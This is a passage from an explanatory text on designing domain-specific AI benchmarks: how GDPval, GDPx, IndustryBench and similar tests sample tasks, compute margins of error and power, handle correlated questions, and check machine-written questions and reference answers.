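Frequency is the easiest to measure because most offices keep logs, but it gives almost no weight to the rare task that can wreck a well. Pay is also easy to find, but it measures what an employer spends on a task, not the damage a mistake does. The possible loss is closest to what a safety manager cares about, but it is the hardest to estimate. If a wrong kick calculation cost $10,000 instead of $100,000, B would beat A by 74% to 68%. A builder who publishes the score for each kind of task lets readers apply their own weights.

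How much of the office's work a test covers also depends on how the tasks are weighted. A test made up only of daily reports covers 80% of the office's tasks, 30% of its hours and 6% of its possible losses.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), built at OpenAI, is the best-known attempt to sample work by its economic value. The team began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those that consist mostly of computer work.

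GDPval selected occupations using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation. GPT-4o labelled every task as digital or not. The team weighted the tasks by O*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. The final list has 44 occupations, with five from each of nine sectors except retail trade, which has four. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

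Patwardhan and colleagues then recruited people who did these jobs. Candidates needed at least four years of experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants were accepted, and those accepted had 14 years of experience on average. Each wrote tasks based on their own work and matched the requests to the O*NET list. A task included the request, any files needed and the finished product, and went through at least three human reviews.

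*GDPval* has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each. The poster that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, shows one of these tasks. The model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii and must turn a document of notes and a document of screenshots into a printable guide to taking reservations. The median public task takes a professional five hours. The mean is less certain because the paper gives 404 minutes in one place and 9.5 hours in another.

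To score a model, experts from the occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional, and ranked the deliverables. A grader's first look at a task took 109 minutes on average. Despite the missing labels, some graders may have guessed which deliverable came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

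### What GDPval's average stands for

GDPval has the same number of tasks for each occupation, so each counts for 2.3% of the overall score, whatever its economic value. General and operations managers together earn $477 billion a year, and concierges earn $1.8 billion. If the score were weighted by pay, the managers would count for 16% of it and the concierges for 0.06%. The last column below adds up the paper's pay figures by sector.

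| Sector | Share of US GDP | Share of GDPval tasks | Share of the 44 occupations' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | 11% | 2% |
| Government | 11.3% | 11% | 4% |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | 11% | 7% |
| Professional services | 8.1% | 11% | 25% |
| Health care | 7.6% | 11% | 20% |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | 9% | 19% |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | 11% | 9% |
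| Information | 5.4% | 11% | 1% |

Real estate leads the first column because much of its contribution to GDP is rent, which is not pay for anybody's work.

Weighting by pay would also distort the results. GPT-4o labeled registered nursing a mostly digital occupation, and its total pay of $323 billion is the second largest on the list. But GDPval contains no physical tasks, so its nursing items can't represent the bedside care that accounts for much of that pay. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that needs proprietary software, personal data, unwritten know-how or conversation with other people.

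How much of the 44 occupations' work the tasks cover depends on how finely one divides it. The 220 public tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities (63%), such as analysing data, but cover only 208 of 1,470 individual O*NET tasks (14%). The paper's claim to cover most work activities is therefore correct only at the broad level. Still, the experts who rated the public tasks found them typical of their jobs, with an average rating of 4.5 out of 5.

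The nine sectors leave out some industries entirely, including utilities and oil production. A power company that wants to test models on its own engineers' work needs another benchmark, such as EPRI's.

### Results and current scores

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the seven models tested in 2025. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. Models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and did worse as tasks got longer. When the team cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

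Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model saves. A professional lets the model try, spends time $R$ checking the result, and does the job from scratch, in time $H$, if the result isn't good enough. If the model takes time $M$ and wins with probability $w$, the expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to do a job that takes a professional 404 minutes, and checking its work took 109 minutes. If the professional redoes the job whenever GPT-5's work falls short, the expected time at its 39% win rate is 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. Without checking or redoing anything, the professional would finish 90 times as fast. The same procedure with GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, was slower than doing the job by hand. At a win rate of 85% and the same checking time, the professional would work 2.3 times as fast.

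The formula treats all failures alike. Other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% of all the ratings were "catastrophic", which covers failures like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Catastrophic failures therefore make up at most about two in every hundred deliverables that GPT-5 produced. They barely affect a win rate, but they could outweigh everything else in an average weighted by possible loss.

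Scores rose quickly, and the top model had reached about 74% wins and ties by the time of the ICLR poster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

After that, OpenAI moved to a different version of the test. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, gives ratings on GDPval-AA and has no row for the original GDPval. EconoTimes (2026), in an October article on GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores, notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval figure for that model. GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's version, in which each model attempts the 220 public tasks once and a panel of language models compares the results in pairs. Artificial Analysis sets the Elo scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600, so a rating alone doesn't show how a model compares with a professional.

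The late-November leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. A model with a 9-point lead wins about 51 of 100 comparisons. Artificial Analysis had dropped GDPval-AA from its composite index in October.

### GDPx and the case against sampling by GDP

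SemiAnalysis built GDPx partly in response to GDPval. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to sample by share of GDP or from O*NET, because they expect AI revenue to concentrate in a few fields. A concierge's reservation guide, for example, doesn't justify the price of the strongest model. They also say GDPval's tasks are too easy for current models because OpenAI designed it before agents were in real use. GDPx covers eleven domains, including cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI research.

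GDPx separates the leading models better than GDPval-AA does. In late November, Kan and colleagues reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The two benchmarks also rank models differently. On GDPval-AA, no OpenAI model is in the top fifteen, and models from Meta and Moonshot are level with the leader. When GDPx launched, Meta's models and the open ones were well behind. The type of work may explain the difference, and so may the scoring, since GDPval-AA's judges choose between finished documents.

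GDPx's main weakness is that it has no frame. Kan and colleagues rely on their 14 partner companies to make the tasks representative of each domain, and outsiders have no list of work to check the tasks against. They chose the domains using a revenue forecast, which may be wrong. They also wanted tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time, so the scores don't show much about how models do ordinary legal or financial work. At launch, nearly every model scored zero in both of those domains, so neither helped to rank the models.

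Refusals also complicate the average, because safety filters sometimes stop models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those three domains, and consider either one defensible. The full ranking suits a buyer who needs the work done, while the second is better for someone who wants to know what the models are capable of.

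GDPx's approach is reasonable for tracking the strongest models, because easier tests no longer separate them. GDPval is better evidence of what models can do in an occupation, because anyone can check its tasks against O*NET and find the gaps. A company choosing a model for its own field should copy GDPval's method on a smaller scale by listing the field's tasks and rating how often each one arises and how much it matters.

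### Covering a field with fewer questions

Some builders start from documents instead of a list of tasks. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* that such builders tend to collect as many questions as possible without checking what the questions cover. The paper's method, COMP-COMP, aims for comprehensiveness (covering the whole field) and compactness (avoiding questions that repeat each other).

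The method works on embeddings. A program computes one for every passage of source material and every question, then estimates how densely each set fills the space around any point $d$. With $f_S$ for the density of the source material and $f_Q$ for that of the questions, it computes

$$\log\frac{f_S(d)}{f_Q(d)}$$

If the source material is four times as dense around a topic as the questions are, the result is 1.4. A positive result indicates a gap, and the program writes new questions from the passages in the largest gaps, then measures again. Similarly, to keep repetitive passages out of the source material, the program adds a batch only if the correlation between the batch's density pattern and that of the existing passages is below 0.05.

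The researchers, most of them at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, tried this on material about a university and called the result PolyBench. It has 24,883 questions, which they put at 1.7% of the possible ones, so it is compact only relative to a pool of about 1.5 million. Retrieval made a large difference on this material. LLaMA3-8B, a small general model, got 52.5% of the yes/no questions right on its own, about what guessing would give, and 89.3% when a search supplied passages from the collection.

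COMP-COMP measures how well questions cover a body of text, which may differ from how well they cover the work people do. About 56% of PolyBench's questions are about members of staff, while 11% come from forums and FAQs, the only parts that reflect what people wanted to know. In an engineering firm, a method like this would produce many questions about whatever the firm documents at length and few about a short clause that can stop a project. It could also discard too much, because two bridges' drawings may have nearly the same embedding and removing near-duplicates might drop one bridge entirely.

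A builder with a good frame can still use the method to catch chapters of the rule book that the questions miss. The builder can also test compactness directly, by checking whether a few hundred of the questions give the same scores and ranking as the full set.

### The margin of error of a score

Even with a perfect frame, a score from a sample of items is uncertain, because another sample would have given a slightly different one. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen items right, the standard error of its score is

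$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the model's true accuracy on the whole frame lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. With 80% on 142 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.16/142}$, or 3.4 points, and the margin is 6.6 points. The true figure could easily be 74% or 86%, and AusClinBench, which has 142 questions, could not separate its top models. These are the margins in percentage points for other sizes:

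| Items | Score of 50% | Score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | ±20.9 | ±16.7 |
| 142 | ±8.2 | ±6.6 |
| 220 | ±6.6 | ±5.3 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.5 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.8 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. The first row matters because builders often report scores for small parts of a benchmark. IndustryBench has only 22 calculation items, and GDPval has five public tasks per occupation, so its results for a single occupation are very weak evidence.

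The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. For a model that scores zero, it wrongly gives a margin of zero. If GDPx's 206 tasks are spread evenly over its eleven domains, about 19 are in law, and a model that fails all 19 might still be able to do up to 15% of such tasks.

Weights also affect the margin. If each kind of task $j$ has $n_j$ items, the standard error of the weighted score is

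$$\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n_j}}$$

If the drilling office draws 200 items in proportion to frequency, it gets 160 reports, 36 estimates and 4 kick calculations. Model A's frequency-weighted score is then fairly precise, but its score weighted by possible loss has a margin of error of 33 points, because the four kick calculations make up 74% of that score. With 67 items of each kind, the margin falls to 8.5 points, and the office can still compute the frequency-weighted score by reweighting the same items. However, it does only 20 kick calculations a year, so it would need more than three years of records to find 67.

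### Telling two models apart

People usually want to compare models, and a comparison needs more items than a single score does. Builders commonly plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a real difference passes the usual 5% significance test. If each model answers its own random set of items, the number needed per model is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

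The 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For true accuracies of 80% and 75%, the formula gives $7.84 \times 0.3475 / 0.0025$, or about 1,090 items. Few domain benchmarks are that large. GDPx's top two models are 2.9 points apart, which is about six tasks out of 206. If every task counts equally, the leader's score alone has a margin of error of 5.4 points.

Models normally answer the same items, which helps, because an item that both get right or both get wrong says nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the share of items that only the first model gets right, and $c$ the share that only the second does. The number needed is then

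$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

If the first model alone is right on 10% of items ($b$) and the second alone on 5% ($c$), the accuracies still differ by 5 points, but about 460 items are enough. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, $b$ would be 20% and $c$ 15%, and the formula would again give 1,090 items.

In Keng and Sun's jargon test, the general model beat the medical one by 5.7 points on 2,990 items. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a margin of error of 2.5 points for that difference. Counting only the 565 items where exactly one model was right reduces it to 1.5 points. Benchmark builders can let others do this calculation by publishing each model's result on every item as well as the totals.

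### Questions that share a document

All these formulas assume that questions are independent. Builders often write several questions from one document, since finding a good document takes more work than writing another question about it. But a model that has seen a pump manual in training will probably do well on all the questions about that pump, and a model that misreads a table may miss every question based on it.

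The usual correction needs the number of questions per document, $m$, and the correlation $\rho$ between a model's results on two questions from the same document. The effective number of items is the actual number divided by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. A benchmark of 1,000 such questions is about as precise as one with 526 independent questions, and the margin of error on a score of 80% grows from 2.5 to 3.4 points. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. According to Artificial Analysis, the 91 tasks of AA-Briefcase come from only four business scenarios. At the same correlation, they would be about as precise as 29 independent tasks.

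Repeated attempts and repeated grades have the same problem. In GDPval, each model produced three deliverables per task and three experts graded each one, for 1,980 grades per model. If those grades were independent, the margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would be 2.2 points. If two grades of the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.4 times as large and the margin is 4.1 points.

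A builder can estimate the true margin without knowing $\rho$ by resampling whole documents. A program draws documents at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the benchmark contains, then computes the score from all their questions. After a few thousand rounds, the spread of the scores gives the margin. The estimate is unreliable when the benchmark has only a handful of documents.

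Writing more questions from the same documents soon stops helping, because the effective number of questions from $D$ documents cannot exceed $D/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same document. At a correlation of 0.1, twenty documents are equivalent to at most 200 independent questions. A set of 1,000 questions is equivalent to about 526 independent questions if they are spread evenly over 100 documents, and about 909 if they are spread over 500.

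## Where the questions come from

A benchmark with 500 independent questions needs nearly as many separate cases or documents. Questions come from four main sources: specialists' own cases, published documents, records of real work, and drafts by a language model. Many benchmarks combine them. *IndustryBench* (2026), a test for people who buy industrial goods, consists of questions that a model drafted from Chinese national standards and online product pages.

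### What each source captures and misses

Specialists know what goes wrong on the job and what clients forget to mention, and they can build that into a question. DAYJOB: Tax does this in its question about the company that thought it worked only in Alabama. But specialists' time is expensive, and they can only write about work they have done. They may also choose a memorable case over the ordinary ones that make up most of their work, and the answer may rest on one person's opinion, as with the deadline that Anna didn't ask about.

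Anyone can look up the answer to a question drawn from a published document, so Epstein could write 142 questions about Australian medical rules on his own. But such documents contain little about how often a rule comes up or the know-how that engineers pass on by word of mouth.

Records of real work show what people ask and how they phrase it. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared 322 questions that students supplied in a survey with 1,851 that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from a university faculty's documents. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. The generated questions drew on 165 sources, while the students' drew on 53, mostly about administration and procedures. Students also asked about matters that the generated questions never covered.

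Such records rarely come with correct answers. For example, *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) used questions that staff at the software company Pega had asked two internal chatbots. Specialists removed the irrelevant questions and corrected the chatbots' answers, which left 94 questions about one product and 99 about sales. An answer key made this way may still favour models that write like the original chatbots.

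A language model can draft thousands of questions quickly and cheaply, but the questions will have the same gaps as the text it works from, and the model adds mistakes of its own. IndustryBench reports how many of its draft questions failed each check.

### IndustryBench: 230,000 drafts for 2,049 questions

The developers started with 13,000 Chinese national standards (GB/T) and about 630,000 product records from industrial shopping sites. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max model wrote questions and answers from these texts.

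| Stage | Questions left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting by Qwen3-Max | about 230,000 | – |
| Removal of near-duplicates | about 180,000 | 78% |
| Screening by Qwen3-Max for clarity and answerability | 68,868 | 38% |
| Check against web search | 20,457 | 30% |
| Check of every claim, with corrections to answers | about 9,600 | 47% |
| Sampling and final clean-up | 2,049 | 21% |

For the web check, Qwen3-Max wrote three Google searches per question and collected the top five results from each. It then judged whether at least one outside source supported the core facts. This removed 70.3% of the questions that had passed the model's own screening.

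The web check could reject correct questions, because the pressure rating of one seller's valve may appear only on that seller's page. It could also pass incorrect ones, and the next stage, which checked each number and standard code separately, removed more than half of the questions that had passed. The web check also favours facts that are easy to find online. Models have probably seen those facts in training, so the finished test may be easier than one that covered the full range of standards.

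The developers originally planned to use buyer-seller messages as a third source. In a pilot, questions drawn from the messages often depended on unstated details of a deal and on claims that nobody could confirm elsewhere. The developers dropped the messages because they couldn't tell whether a high score reflected industrial knowledge. Dropping them made the answers easier to check but removed the only source that showed what buyers ask. The final questions, 79% from product records and 21% from standards, reflect what sellers and standards bodies publish. Only 31 cover diagnosing faults.

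### An unsafe answer scores zero

Models answered without documents or search. Qwen3-Max scored each answer from 0 to 3 against the reference answer. In a separate step, it compared the answer with the original standard or product record and flagged any contradiction of a safety requirement. If $r_i$ is the first score for question $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, the final score is

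$$s_i = r_i\,(1-v_i)$$

One question asks what kind of vacuum hose is safe for cleaning up dust where there is a risk of explosion. The answer is an anti-static hose. A model that gives this answer but also recommends equipment without the required explosion protection gets zero.

The developers chose this rule because a buyer can't use a mostly correct answer that breaks a safety limit. But it gives a dangerous answer the same score as a blank one, zero. The source for most questions is a seller's own page, and contradicting a seller isn't always dangerous. A specialist who reviewed 200 answers confirmed 24 of the model's 27 flags and found no violations it had missed.

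The tests covered 17 models in February 2026, all since superseded. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | First score | Flagged answers | Final score | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.25 | 12.5% | 2.08 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.13 | 2.8% | 2.07 | 6 → 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.08 | 5.1% | 1.97 | 11 → 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.17 | 17.2% | 1.93 | 3 → 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.11 | 14.4% | 1.81 | 8 → 13 |

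The top four models were too close to separate statistically. All 17 models did worst on standards and terminology, averaging 1.46, compared with 2.21 on how industrial processes work. The same weakness appeared in the English, Russian and Vietnamese versions of the test. It also fits the earlier results on drilling codes and Australian medical rules.

Extended reasoning lowered the scores of 12 of the 13 models tested with it. The average final score fell by 0.17 points, and the average safety penalty grew by the same amount, so the answers matched the reference about as well as before. The developers suggest that models give longer answers after reasoning and add details that contradict the source. Penalizing those details is fair in one sense, because a buyer might act on them. But a longer answer also gives the judge more to penalize, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

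### One model family at every stage

Qwen3-Max drafted and screened the questions, judged the web evidence, corrected the answers, scored the models and flagged the violations. Six of the seven models whose results determined which questions count as hard were Qwen models, as were nine of the 17 models on the leaderboard. The benchmark could favor Qwen models because its questions are ones that Qwen3-Max rated as clear, with answers it rated as correct.

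The developers checked whether the scoring favoured Qwen models. Gemini and Claude, acting as judges, agreed with Qwen3-Max about as often on Qwen models' answers as on other models' answers, and Qwen3-Max itself ranked only eighth. The safety step is less reassuring, because it moved five of the nine Qwen models up the ranking and none down, while it moved two of the other eight up and four down. Still, the two models with the most flagged answers, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, are also Qwen models, so the pattern may come from how the models write rather than from bias.

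None of these checks covers the drafting of the questions. The developers could have another company's model draft a few hundred questions from the same standards and see whether the Qwen models keep their rankings.

### Other benchmarks drafted from documents

Guo, Kai and colleagues (2025) propose a survey-based method in *SDBench* that reduces the need for specialists and spreads questions evenly over a field, and they used it to build a test for bridge engineering. Even coverage prevents one well-documented topic from dominating the score, but the students' questions above suggest that real demand is far from even.

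*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence benchmark drawn only from open-access American military doctrine and a decade of official news. The researchers set aside 1,200 passages, from which models drafted 8,163 questions. GPT-5 then filtered them, leaving 2,638 open-ended and 973 multiple-choice questions. The researchers also trained their own defence model, leaving out the 1,200 passages but including about 255,000 questions and answers made by the same process. The model can't have memorised the test, but it had a lot of practice with that style of question, which the general models it is compared with lacked.

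For *TMIQ*, a test of electronic measurement, Olowe and Chitnis (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 questions, mostly from textbooks, each with about 20 wrong answers for the tested model to rank against the right one. They wrote another 101 questions by hand, each asking for the exact command that makes a particular oscilloscope do something. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the generated questions and GPT-4o on the handwritten ones, though the two sets test different skills. Olowe and Chitnis warn that generated questions may drift towards general topics and miss the finer points of fields such as radio-frequency design. They also found that models generally scored higher on questions written by models of their own family.

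Specialists can also take part during drafting. For *L2-Bench*, a test of how well models design language lessons, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) at Oxford University Press and elsewhere produced 1,000 tasks in batches of at most 144. Specialists reviewed each batch, and their comments shaped the next one. This lets specialists catch a recurring fault within 144 tasks, whereas a single check at the end would find it only after all 1,000 had been produced.

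### Do machine-written questions rank systems correctly?

Someone choosing a model can live with a test that is too easy, as long as it puts the candidates in the right order. Researchers usually measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. They take every pair of systems, count the $C$ pairs that both rankings put in the same order and the $D$ pairs in opposite orders, and compute

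$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, tested model-written queries on 31 document-search systems from a 2023 competition. GPT-4 and a smaller model, T5, wrote 97 queries from randomly chosen passages, and professional assessors kept 31 of them. People then marked which documents were relevant to each query. The resulting ranking put 422 of the 465 pairs of systems in the same order as a ranking from 51 real queries (Kendall's $\tau = 0.815$). When GPT-4 also marked the documents, $\tau$ was 0.857.

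Many builders count only the passage that inspired the query as relevant, but this shortcut did badly. It lowered $\tau$ to 0.157, which means agreement on 269 of 465 pairs, little better than chance. Other passages often answer the query equally well, and this rule penalizes systems that find them. Kim's aerospace benchmark, STELLA, also has only one correct passage per query, so small differences between the search methods it compares may not be reliable.

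In the Pega study, van Elburg and colleagues ranked systems that search a set of documents and have a model answer from the results. They varied either the search settings or the model that writes the answers, and compared rankings based on real or human-written questions with rankings based on questions GPT-4o wrote. The rankings agreed fairly well when the search settings varied, with an average $\tau$ of 0.84 on one measure of how closely answers match the reference and 0.67 on two others, though only 0.08 on a measure of search precision. Agreement was poor when the answering model varied, and some rankings were partly reversed.

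The researchers suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific, and may have favoured GPT-4o's style. But the samples were small, with only four settings or five models per comparison and about 100 questions per set. Four settings give six pairs, so swapping two adjacent settings in the ranking lowers $\tau$ from 1 to 0.67.

The best search settings can also depend on where the questions come from. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, set-ups that did well on the generated questions did much worse on the students' questions, and tuning on the generated questions led to choosing a slower search method.

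Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA covers the implications of negated statements, and DROP covers counting and arithmetic with facts in a text. Crowd workers had written the originals. Language researchers often rated the new questions as more valid than the old ones. The scores, out of 100, were:

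| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

On DROP, the generated questions were much easier but ranked the five models in the same order. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first, and $\tau$ was −0.2. Part of that change may be chance, since the top four models on the generated CondaQA are within five points of each other. Gill and colleagues found nothing in the questions' validity from which a builder could have predicted the change, so a panel of reviewers can't replace a comparison of scores.

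Crowd workers, students and office staff wrote most of the human questions in these studies. The few comparisons with specialists' questions look better. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared questions written by Claude with 281 that people took from a machine-learning textbook, and the models' rankings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.91. The reported p-value, 0.012, corresponds to a comparison of just six models. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), models marked mathematical proofs, and their results on expert-labelled and generated sets had a correlation of 0.89. One model, a reasoning version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, did much worse on the generated set than on the expert-labelled one, so the generated set would have misled anyone considering that model.

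Generated questions can be harder than human-written ones. Scale AI's *CoverSynth* (2026) generates questions that target different weaknesses of search systems. On one collection of documents, all 12 systems tested could answer 91% of the human-written questions but only 12% of the generated ones. In a related experiment, the generated questions distinguished the models in all 12 comparisons, and the human-written ones did so in 4. This makes the generated questions more useful for telling systems apart, but these results don't show that they would rank systems in the same order as questions from a company's own staff.

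### Do models do better on their own family's questions?

The evidence on favouritism is mixed. TMIQ found it, and so did *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), in which translation tests written by a model favoured that model. This held even when the model had written only the text to translate and no reference answer, perhaps because each model's texts resemble one another, whatever the topic. However, *DevBench* (2026) had three companies' models write 684 programming tasks each and found no significant advantage for a model from the same company. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) also found no consistent advantage in tests that ask models to spot the odd part of a text.

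The 2024 search study found little or no bias towards systems built on the model that wrote the queries. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same data and did find some. When GPT-4 graded the documents, systems built on GPT models gained 0.032 on one measure of search quality, with no clear gain on the other. GPT-4 also graded all systems more generously than people did, which distorted absolute scores more than rankings.

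One possible explanation is that style affects scores less in programming than in translation, because a program either works or doesn't. If so, a drilling calculation is safer to generate than a question about how to explain a drilling risk. Using a stronger model to write the questions may also help. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that more capable models tend to write better and more complex tests, but the only human check was one person's ratings of 50 tasks.

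Generated questions are good enough for rough comparisons, such as separating a bad search set-up from a good one, but much weaker for choosing between two similar language models. A company could collect 100 real questions from its staff, test its main candidates on both the real and the generated questions, and see whether they rank in the same order. A sample of 100 would show a large reversal but not a small one.

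### Financial documents made from their answers

Finding the right figure in a document is a common office task, but writing the answer key for it is slow. Mantle, which sells software for managing private investments, avoids this work in AWE-Bench by producing the documents itself. For example, a program might generate the facts that an investor must pay a fund $250,000 by 14 March, then write a letter around them. Those facts serve as the answer key, so nobody has to read the letter to find the answers.

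Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark* page describes five styles of letter, from bullet lists to a long report with an appendix. Models extract names, dates and numbers, and a program sorts their mistakes into types, such as amounts that are off by a power of ten because the model missed that a table was in thousands. Accuracy at launch ranged from about 16% to 94%. Values that a model makes up for blank fields don't lower its accuracy, so a buyer also has to check the separate count of these errors.

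The method gives exact answers, publishes no investor's data and uses documents that no model can have been trained on. But those documents contain only the kinds of problems that the developers thought of. Real letters can be crooked scans, have totals that don't add up, or use a fund's old name after a merger. In *Introducing AWE-Bench*, Mantle co-founder Forde (2026) says companies still need to test models on their own mix of documents.

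The invented company in EnterpriseRAG-Bench has the same limitation. *WinSyn* (2026) tries to reduce it by simulating projects that last several months and involve up to 25 employees, then generating their emails together with questions and answers. The information is scattered and sometimes ambiguous, as in a real inbox. Builders can check realism by running a few models on 50 real documents and comparing the kinds of mistakes with those the models make on generated documents. If models mostly misread tables in the generated letters but mostly miss dates in the real ones, the generated letters need changing.

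### Copyright and paid standards

Many standards bodies, including ISO and ASTM, sell their standards and hold the copyright. A benchmark can usually include questions about a limit that a standard sets, because copyright generally protects the wording and not the limit itself. Publishing the full clause is riskier, but the staged test described earlier needs it to distinguish failures of recall from failures of application.

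IndustryBench released the questions, the answers and the source details needed for checking, but not the full standards or raw product pages, so anyone without the standard can't see whether a neighbouring clause changes the answer. Another developer could publish only the standard's number, edition and clause, and let users supply their own licensed copy. An invented standard, like the drilling manual in the staged test, can be published in full, but it can't test whether a model knows a real one.

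Paid standards also interfere with web checks like IndustryBench's. If a limit appears only in a paywalled document, a search may find nothing to confirm it, and the check would throw out a correct question. The benchmark may then lack a field's paywalled rules, which are probably the ones models are least familiar with.

### Confidential records

Confidentiality keeps much of the best material out of public tests. Real search logs are very hard to get outside the search companies, according to Rahmani and colleagues. The two sets of staff questions in the Pega study are proprietary, and GDPval left out tasks that need personal data. SALUTE relies on open-access documents, so it tests models on what armed forces publish, which may differ from what their staff handle. Companies also have to check their contracts before using a hosted model to draft questions from client files, because this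 sends the files to the model's provider.

Removing names is often not enough to make a record anonymous, because a well's depth, its region and the date of an accident may identify the well to anyone in the industry. But removing more can ruin the question. Deleting the places from the Alabama company's dispatch log, for example, would delete the answer. Anna's case depends on dates, and moving them all by three years would keep the intervals the same but might put the case under different tax law. Cleaning also removes a company's private codes, such as "FZ" in the seller's email.

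A specialist can instead rebuild the case with invented facts. For example, the company could operate in five other states with similar rules, and the specialist would solve the case again to get a new answer. That takes nearly as much work as writing a question from scratch. If the original client allows it, the firm can run the same models on both versions in-house, then publish the rebuilt version and the difference between the two sets of scores.

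## Reference answers and expert agreement

When a specialist rewrites a client's case with invented facts, the answer key depends on that one person's solution. Many specialist benchmarks get their answer keys in a similar way, and recent audits have found faults in between 2% and 74% of the questions.

### What makes an answer correct

A specialist answer may be correct because an authoritative text establishes it, because it follows from a calculation, or because competent people in the field agree on it. One item can need more than one of these. In the question about the kick, the operator's manual sets the safety margin, and a calculation converts it into a mud density.

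A source document settles a question only for one place and one date, as the outdated rheumatic fever rule in AusClinBench showed. People also misread documents. In BIRD, a widely used set of questions that a model has to turn into database queries, annotators treated grades 1 to 12 of American schools as "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. The answer key should name the document, edition and clause so that a reviewer can check the reading.

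A calculation leaves less room for dispute if the question states its conventions. The answer of 35.3 megapascals for the slanted well is based on a gravity of 9.81 metres per second squared, and an engineer who rounds that to 10 gets 36.0. The builder has to state the value or accept a range of answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case from CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. One question asks for the energy of a magnetic system without giving the system's formula, and two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

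Expert agreement is the hardest thing to establish about a reference answer, because an answer based on one expert's opinion looks the same on paper as one that experts agree on. The Agentic Analyst, a newsletter by a former hedge fund analyst, describes a question about Norwegian Cruise Line in FrontierFinance, a benchmark from the company Samaya. The answer key has 199 criteria, and 191 of them reproduce one person's model of the cruise line's debt, including assumptions that another analyst could reasonably change.

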